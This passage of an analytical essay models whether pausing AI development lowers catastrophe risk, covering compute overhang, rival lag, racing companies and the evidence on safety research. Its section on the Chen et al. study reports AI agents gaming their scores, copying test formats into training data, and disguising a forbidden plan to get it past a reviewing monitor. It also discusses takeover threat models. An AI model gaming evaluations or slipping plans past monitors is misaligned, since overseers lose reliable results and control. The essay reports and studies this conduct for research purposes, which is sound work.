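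To isolate the exposure, Gan assumes that safety research teaches nothing. One of his rules cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of a company's computing power and raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent, which stretches takeoff from 18 to 30 months. Without any learning, this raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 points, from 75 to about 80 percent. Another rule makes companies do their research with older models. It delays them mostly late in takeoff and raises the risk by 16.8 points.

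Even weak research can reverse this result. If researchers learn at a hundredth of the rate that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example, the limits on computing power still raise the risk by 4.6 points. At a quarter of that rate, the limits lower the risk by 15 points.

### Computing power that keeps growing

A pause can also lower the risk even if nobody learns anything, because companies keep installing chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root. A company that pauses for the first twelve months of takeoff resumes with four times the computing power it had when it paused, so its research starts out twice as fast as it would have without the pause. It finishes only 5.2 months late.

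The company spends an extra year with its first, fairly safe model and less time with each of the later, more dangerous ones. The year of waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, and moving through the later models faster removes 0.201. The risk falls by 4.7 points, from 75 to about 70 percent, without any contribution from safety research.

The pause's benefit depends on the first model being much safer than the last. If every model were equally dangerous, the pause would add 5.2 months of exposure and have no benefit. Starting later also weakens the case for a pause, as it does when research works. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

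All of this assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If companies make more mistakes when they hurry, catching up after a delay could add more risk than the delay removed. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. AI researchers call this unused capacity an overhang, and Bostrom counts it among the ways a pause could backfire.

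The size of this effect depends on how danger grows with speed. Suppose the step hazard per month rises with the square of the speed, so that making the same advance twice as fast is twice as dangerous. If the risk at full speed is kept at 75 percent, a calculation from Gan's formulas shows that catching up after the early pause adds 0.287 to the cumulative hazard. This more than cancels the exposure saved, so the pause raises the risk to almost 78 percent.

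A company can avoid the overhang by resuming at its old pace. After a year of growth, an eighth of its computing power does the work that half did before, so it can put the rest into safety or customer services. In Gan's main scenario, where safety research works, a year-long pause spent on safety near the start of takeoff leaves a 20 percent risk if the company resumes with its full research share and about 15 percent if it keeps to the old pace.

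### When a rival continues

A rival that keeps working limits how long a developer can delay the first launch. Suppose the leader could launch today, its rival is seven months behind, and the leader stops for a year. If the rival continues at its normal speed and launches as soon as it can, the world gets seven months of delay instead of twelve. In general, the effective delay is the shorter of

- the leader's pause, and
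- the rival's lag divided by its speed during the pause, as a fraction of its normal speed.

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, and an article on ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. The article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had no American advances to follow.

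The second estimate starts from computing power. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress found that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months by training on the outputs of American models. The author suspects the true gain is larger, because followers can also buy training data cheaply a few months later, copy proven methods and steal secrets.

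The table shows the running example for a leader that stops for a year, assuming that safety research continues everywhere and that the rival's technology is as safe as the leader's would have been on the same date.

| Rival's lag | Rival's speed during the pause | Effective delay | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Normal | 7 months | 0.59 points |
| 9 months | Normal | 9 months | 0.75 points |
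| 7 months | Two thirds of normal | 10.5 months | 0.88 points |
| 7 months | Half of normal | 12 months | 1.00 points |
| 13 months | Normal | 12 months | 1.00 points |

The 13-month row applies to a rival that could never follow the leader. A pause that begins now leaves the existing American models available to copy, so a rival could close much of the gap quickly and then slow down as it ran out of work to follow. The AI Futures Project's estimates of China's lag and of the year it would need to catch up imply something similar, with China moving at an average of between a third and two thirds of normal speed.

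The rival's care matters as much as its speed. After seven months of research, the risk in the running example is 19.4 percent. If the rival's launch were 3 percent more dangerous than that, its risk would be 20 percent, and the leader's pause would only have changed who launched.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring companies to wait longer before releasing finished models to the public. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap between them might stay the same or widen. But American companies would keep building more capable models in the meantime. If the main danger comes from companies using AI to build its successors, holding back the public release does not delay the launch.

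Better protection of American models would make pauses easier. ChinaTalk cites early evidence from Anthropic that new safeguards have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Users can still see what a coding model does, and those actions are useful training data even when the model's reasoning is hidden.

### Companies racing for a prize

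Rivals within one country can undo a delay in the same way. In Gan's model of three racing companies, arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three. Gan assumes that each company contributes a third of the total hazard, so a company that speeds up gets the full improvement in its odds but counts only a third of the danger it adds.

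Gan measures the difference by the fall in cumulative hazard that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. For a rule that binds all the companies, it is their monthly discount rate, r. For a single company among N, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the value at stake and κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds. With r at 0.25 percent, three companies, π at one half and κ at 0.075, this comes to about 8.3 percent, 33 times the figure for a common rule. A one-year lead then multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan did not measure κ. He chose it so that the companies would put half of their computing power into capability research, as they do in the takeoff scenario.

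If one of the three companies cuts this share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction if all three made the same cut. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the two rivals finish after about 20 months instead of 18, so the frontier is delayed by about two months even though one company has practically stopped.

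The figure falls from 75 to 57 percent mostly because the stopped company's own share of the hazard almost disappears. If the danger depended mainly on whoever finished first, the company's decision to stop would reduce it much less.

The companies would also race harder under a rule that raised each one's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, just as they do when safety research is more productive. They would put all their remaining computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers. The risk would still fall, but only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the companies also coordinated their speed. Gan likewise expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

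A delay could also give new competitors time to reach the frontier. In the main version of Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two racing companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. If the companies published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace best for them jointly. But foreign rivals would receive the findings too, which would shorten the lag that makes a national pause possible.

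### Where the safety effort goes

The value of a one-year delay also depends on whether companies do more or less safety research than usual during that year. The next table applies Gan's earlier formula to the running example, with 5 percent as the usual share of computing power dedicated to safety research. Under that formula, half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power.

| Safety's share of computing power during the year | Effective delay | Fall in risk |
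|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 0.51 points |
| 2.5% | 10.2 months | 0.86 points |
| 5% | 12.0 months | 1.00 points |
| 10% | 14.5 months | 1.20 points |
| 55% | 25.9 months | 2.10 points |

Some safety work may also make AI more capable. If a fifth of it did in the takeoff scenario, a year-long pause that moved research computing power into safety would lower the risk by at most 48.7 points, instead of 54.8.

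Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also slows development, which gives safety researchers more time. In one case he examines, this lowers the hazard by 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers. But if safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as he assumes, slower development would add more exposure than protection, and it would be better to take the computing power from customers.

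Halving capability research again causes a shorter delay than the size of the cut suggests. A company that does this at the start of takeoff finishes 4.1 months late, but it would finish 7.5 months late if computing power did not grow.

Added safety work can reduce the risk substantially without any delay. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their AI services during takeoff, and the company does most of the added safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. From a starting risk of 25 percent, it falls to 14. A government that could require this without a pause should include it in the baseline. A year-long pause would then have less risk left to remove, and at the fitted learning rate would lower it by roughly 27 points instead of 35.

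Gan cites Anthropic's accounts as evidence of how companies divide their computing power today. In one week of 2026, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research computing power for safety. The share in Gan's scenario is 9 percent, so a year at Anthropic's share might yield somewhat less learning than he assumes, although one week is a small sample.

A short delay may not reduce the supply of computing power much, because companies sign contracts for most of it years ahead. Over a longer delay, a company that could not use its chips profitably would eventually buy fewer. Safety research would then have less computing power, but the overhang would also be smaller. The number of safety researchers could rise if capability researchers with less to do joined them, or fall if a company that was losing revenue cut both groups.

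### Political effects

A rule can change what companies and governments do after it ends, and some of these changes could outweigh the benefit of the research it makes possible. An overhang speeds up later development even if everyone obeys the rule. If the rule limits the share of computing power used for capability research, companies could also respond by buying more chips. A company limited to 7.7 percent instead of 50 percent would need 6.5 times as much computing power to restore its original speed.

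The delay can also change who controls the technology. If only careful developers pause, less careful ones take the lead. Pausing after a system is finished also gives thieves more time to steal it, as Christiano fears. If every company slows down equally, their order stays the same, but Gan notes that any one of them could still improve its odds by secretly speeding up.

An early pause can also reduce political support for a later, more valuable one. In the running example, an extra year now is worth about 0.6 points if the dangerous system is still ten years away, while the first year of research with the finished system available is worth 5.2 points under Bostrom's schedule. An early pause therefore does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of the later one by more than about 12 percentage points. That could happen if the public saw no benefit from the first pause and refused a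 second.

One pause could also make the next easier, because governments that had enforced the first would have inspectors, rules and perhaps an international agreement ready. A late pause would also have the advantages that Bostrom names: a real system to study and perhaps faster medical progress.

### The running example with half a year of research

Suppose the one-year delay yields only six months of research, as in Gan's model when companies reserve no computing power for safety. Suppose also, for illustration, that keeping the finished technology unused for a year carries a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe through theft or an accident. The table compares this year with the original one. It uses a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year for humanity's chance of success, and Bostrom's lifespans with today's actual death rate for people now alive.

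| Effect of the delay | Full year of research | Half a year of research | Half a year of research and added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk at launch | 1.00 points | 0.51 points | 0.51 points |
| Change in humanity's chance of success | +0.92 points | +0.43 points | +0.27 points |
| Change in expected life per person now alive | +6.4 years | −0.5 years | −2.7 years |

The delay still improves humanity's odds, but it no longer lengthens the average life. With Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 percent, the loss per person grows from 13 years to 22. Of the six cases based on Jones's model, the delay remains worthwhile in four, roughly breaks even in one, and is not worthwhile in the one where γ is 1.01 and a successful launch also halves the death rate.

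The added exposure could easily be larger. If the hazard of Gan's first models is scaled down to fit a technology with a 20 percent risk, a year of exposure to them adds a risk of about 0.45 percent, and the improvement in humanity's odds shrinks to 0.06 percentage points. At the original 0.2 percent, the year has to yield about three months of research to improve humanity's odds, and more than eight months to lengthen the lives of people now alive.

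## What evidence there is on how much safety research reduces risk

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. That would require comparing a technology's danger with and without the research, and there are no cases to count if the catastrophe has never happened. The existing evidence consists of judgments by people who study the problem, experiments on current AI systems, and the accident records of older technologies. The judgments estimate this reduction directly, but nobody can check them. Other researchers can repeat the experiments, but these deal with much smaller failures. Accident records cover decades of real harm, though mostly harm that people survived and learned from.

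### What people expect a pause to achieve

In the discussion of Grace's essay, Greenblatt guesses that a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less would cut existential risk from AI by about half, perhaps more, because it would massively increase total safety work. Halving the risk in five years at a constant rate means removing 13 percent of the remaining risk each year. If two years were enough, the rate would be 29 percent.

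Matthew Barnett doubts that any delay, however long or well timed, would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. He thinks he and Greenblatt reach different conclusions about pausing mainly because they disagree on this factual question, but he admits he has said little to justify his view.

The table converts several judgments into annual rates.

| Source | Judgment | Share removed in a year |
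|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett | Even a long delay achieves very little | Close to 0% |
| McAleese | Each year removes one point from an initial 50 | 2% of the risk at first |
| Greenblatt | A five-year pause halves the risk | 13% of the risk |
| AI Futures Project, as modelled by Gan | A slower takeoff lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent | 64% of later hazard |

Some of this spread comes from different ideas about what people would do with the time. One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts the chance of extinction or a lasting loss of human control at 98 percent if the leading companies keep advancing in anything like the way they do now, and thinks regulation would lower the danger very little as long as the companies' research continued. The reader still wants as much delay as possible, in the hope that someone finds a completely different solution.

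Another reader suspects that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and would use the extra decades to raise human intelligence. Kokotajlo thinks intelligence is very unlikely to rise much across the whole population, even in sixty years.

Estimates also depend on whether safety measures fail together. In another online discussion, one participant guessed that ordinary safety research, done very well and at the right time, would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50 to 5 percent. A second participant objected that the measures were too closely correlated to reduce the risk that much. Three measures that would each prevent half of all takeovers would leave an eighth of the risk if they worked independently, but half of it if they all failed in the same cases.

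Even a completed pause would do little to settle the dispute between Greenblatt and Barnett. Suppose the risk is 20 percent, the world pauses for five years, and the launch then goes well. The chance of that outcome was 90 percent if the pause halved the risk and 80 percent if it did nothing. Someone who had found both views equally likely should now give Greenblatt's view a 53 percent chance. A single launch gives forecasters only one result to learn from, whereas weather forecasters improve by checking thousands of forecasts against the weather.

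### Experiments on AI systems

Researchers have built public tests for many of the ways AI models misbehave, so some progress in safety is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten such failures, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs).

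For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour using it on a small open model, and received a score. The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one, combined over three to five tests. A method that left even one test unimproved scored zero. A separate check rejected methods that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

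For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also reduced misbehaviour in most of the longer simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The improvements were real but often partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

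Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

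The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. If agents can do much of safety research at that price, far more research could get done in a future year than in a past one, and a decay rate based on past years would be too low.

An early trial applied the approach to a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly stronger than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65 percent in a simulated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it did not compare the two versions' overall safety.

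A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In a few, it copied the format of the tests into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the methods that the study reports as its best came from cheating, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

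### From fewer failures to a lower risk of catastrophe

A model can do much better on such tests while the probability of catastrophe hardly changes. Suppose researchers halve the hazard from every failure they can measure and leave all other hazards unchanged. The table shows the effect on the 20 percent risk in the running example.

| Share of the hazard that comes from measured failures | Risk after the fixes |
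|---|---|
| All | 10.6% |
| Half | 15.4% |
| A tenth | 19.1% |
| None | 20.0% |

If measured failures make up a tenth of the hazard, halving them reduces the hazard about as much as one year of research does in the running example. The experiments do not show which row is closest to the truth.

Chen and colleagues identify several dangers their agents could miss. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them. Others may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, so each trial would take far longer than half an hour and the agents could try far fewer ideas. They therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the fixes survive the extensive further training on other tasks that commercial models usually go through.

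Quick fixes are also weak evidence for the value of a delay. If agents can solve a problem in two days, developers will probably solve it before launch even without an extra year. The added time would then go mainly to problems that take longer or have no test, which the experiments cover least.

Wrong solutions to some of those problems may go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Research by AI agents could therefore contain systematic errors that both the agents and their human supervisors miss, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next model when they had not.

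Safety research could be harmful if it appears to reduce risk more than it does. Suppose it appears to lower the risk from 20 to 5 percent but really lowers it only to 15. Developers who would accept a 5 percent risk but not a 15 percent one would then launch. If the research had found no solution, they would have known to keep waiting.

The incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are evidence that some dangers have grown despite years of safety research. The systems also became more capable during that time, so the growing danger does not show that the research achieved little.

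Gan's scenario shows that the trend can mislead. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard at the end of takeoff would be 5.6 a month. Research at the usual pace lowers it to 1.20, a cut of almost four fifths, but an observer would see only that the hazard had risen about 250-fold since the start of takeoff. The decay rate depends on how dangerous the same systems would have been without the research, which a count of incidents doesn't measure.

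### Aviation and nuclear power

Air travel has a long enough accident record to calculate how fast its risk has fallen each year. In 2024, MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk per boarding fell by about 7 percent a year for half a century. This is close to the 5 percent in the running example and shows that a steady decline of that size is possible.

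Much of this improvement came from flying, as investigators studied crashes and near misses and airlines acted on what they found. If governments had delayed the first passenger jets by a year, much of that learning would have started a year later. The 7 percent is therefore an estimate of how fast people make a technology safer while using it, not of how much safer a year of research would make its first use.

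It also measures the risk per trip rather than total deaths. If boardings grow by 5 percent a year while the risk of each falls by 7 percent, expected deaths fall by only about 2 percent a year. The difference between risk per use and total risk also matters for AI, whose use is growing quickly.

Nuclear power has had far fewer major accidents, too few to estimate a reliable annual rate of change in risk. The three best known are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Roughly four fifths of all reactor operation has taken place since Chernobyl, but only one of the three accidents happened in that time. This suggests a large improvement, but even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a 10 percent chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the first fifth of operating time.

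There are even fewer events to count for a technology that could end in a single catastrophe. To detect a fall in risk from 20 to 19 percent by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to observe about 25,000 launches at each level of risk.

Researchers can learn about the causes of a catastrophe from smaller accidents if these have the same causes. In one online debate about AI, a participant expected growing danger to show up as more frequent safety failures long before any failure could kill everyone. Others doubt that such warnings are enough. At some point, developers may build the first AI system that could take over if it tried, having tested their safety methods only on systems that could not. Success with the weaker systems would be indirect evidence about the stronger one. Aircraft designers rarely have this problem, because most flights closely resemble earlier ones.

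### What better evidence would be worth

Gan calculates what a regulator could promise with better evidence. In his scenario, the regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly hazard never exceeds 0.0492 and, to prevent a rival from catching up, that no stage of AI development arrives more than a year late. The regulator must choose the rules before knowing how productive safety research is, so the guarantee must hold at the lowest productivity that the evidence does not rule out.

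Gan measures productivity relative to the fitted value, at which a month of research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. Without protection, the state hazard of the final model is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. The company therefore needs safety knowledge of at least

ln(2.82/0.0492) = 4.05,

or almost six halvings of the hazard. If it puts all its computing power into safety, it gains 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, so it needs at least 17.2 months. Takeoff can last at most 30 months, the usual 18 plus the year of delay. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value. Below that, no rule can keep both promises.

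Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because a company that uses all its computing power for safety has none left for development. Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow its original development path a year late. Because computing power keeps growing, development then needs only an eighth of the company's total. If the company uses the rest for safety until the end of takeoff, it keeps both promises as long as its productivity is at least 0.69.

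| Lowest productivity that the regulator cannot rule out | Can it guarantee both promises? | Loss of AI services over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The loss is the share of the value of AI services that customers give up. At a bound of 0.69, customers get no services until takeoff ends after 30 months. If the regulator can rule out any value below the fitted one, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss needs 7.5 months of pure safety research. The company can then give customers 39 percent of its computing power during development, and they lose about half of the first two years' services instead of all of them.

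Evidence that raises the bound from 0.69 to 1 would therefore save almost 9 percent of five years of services. The regulator could also use it for more safety. If productivity is at the fitted value, the plan that gives up more services leaves a 2 percent risk, and the other leaves an 8 percent risk.

Without such evidence, the regulator would have to set a higher hazard limit or allow a longer delay. By Gan's formula, tripling the hazard limit to about 0.15 a month lowers the minimum research productivity from 0.57 to 0.42, and allowing two years of delay instead of one lowers it to 0.41. If the regulator cannot rule out that research is almost useless, it cannot guarantee any limit below the final model's unprotected hazard.

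The guarantee also depends on how much early knowledge still helps with later models. If half of it is lost as AI advances, Gan's plan works only if research is more productive than the fitted value. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is a little evidence that early knowledge remains useful, but takeoff would involve a far greater change. They also suggest using earlier generations of models to train a system that forecasts which new failures will appear in the next. Developers could test its forecasts each time they built a new model, long before they had to rely on them for a launch.
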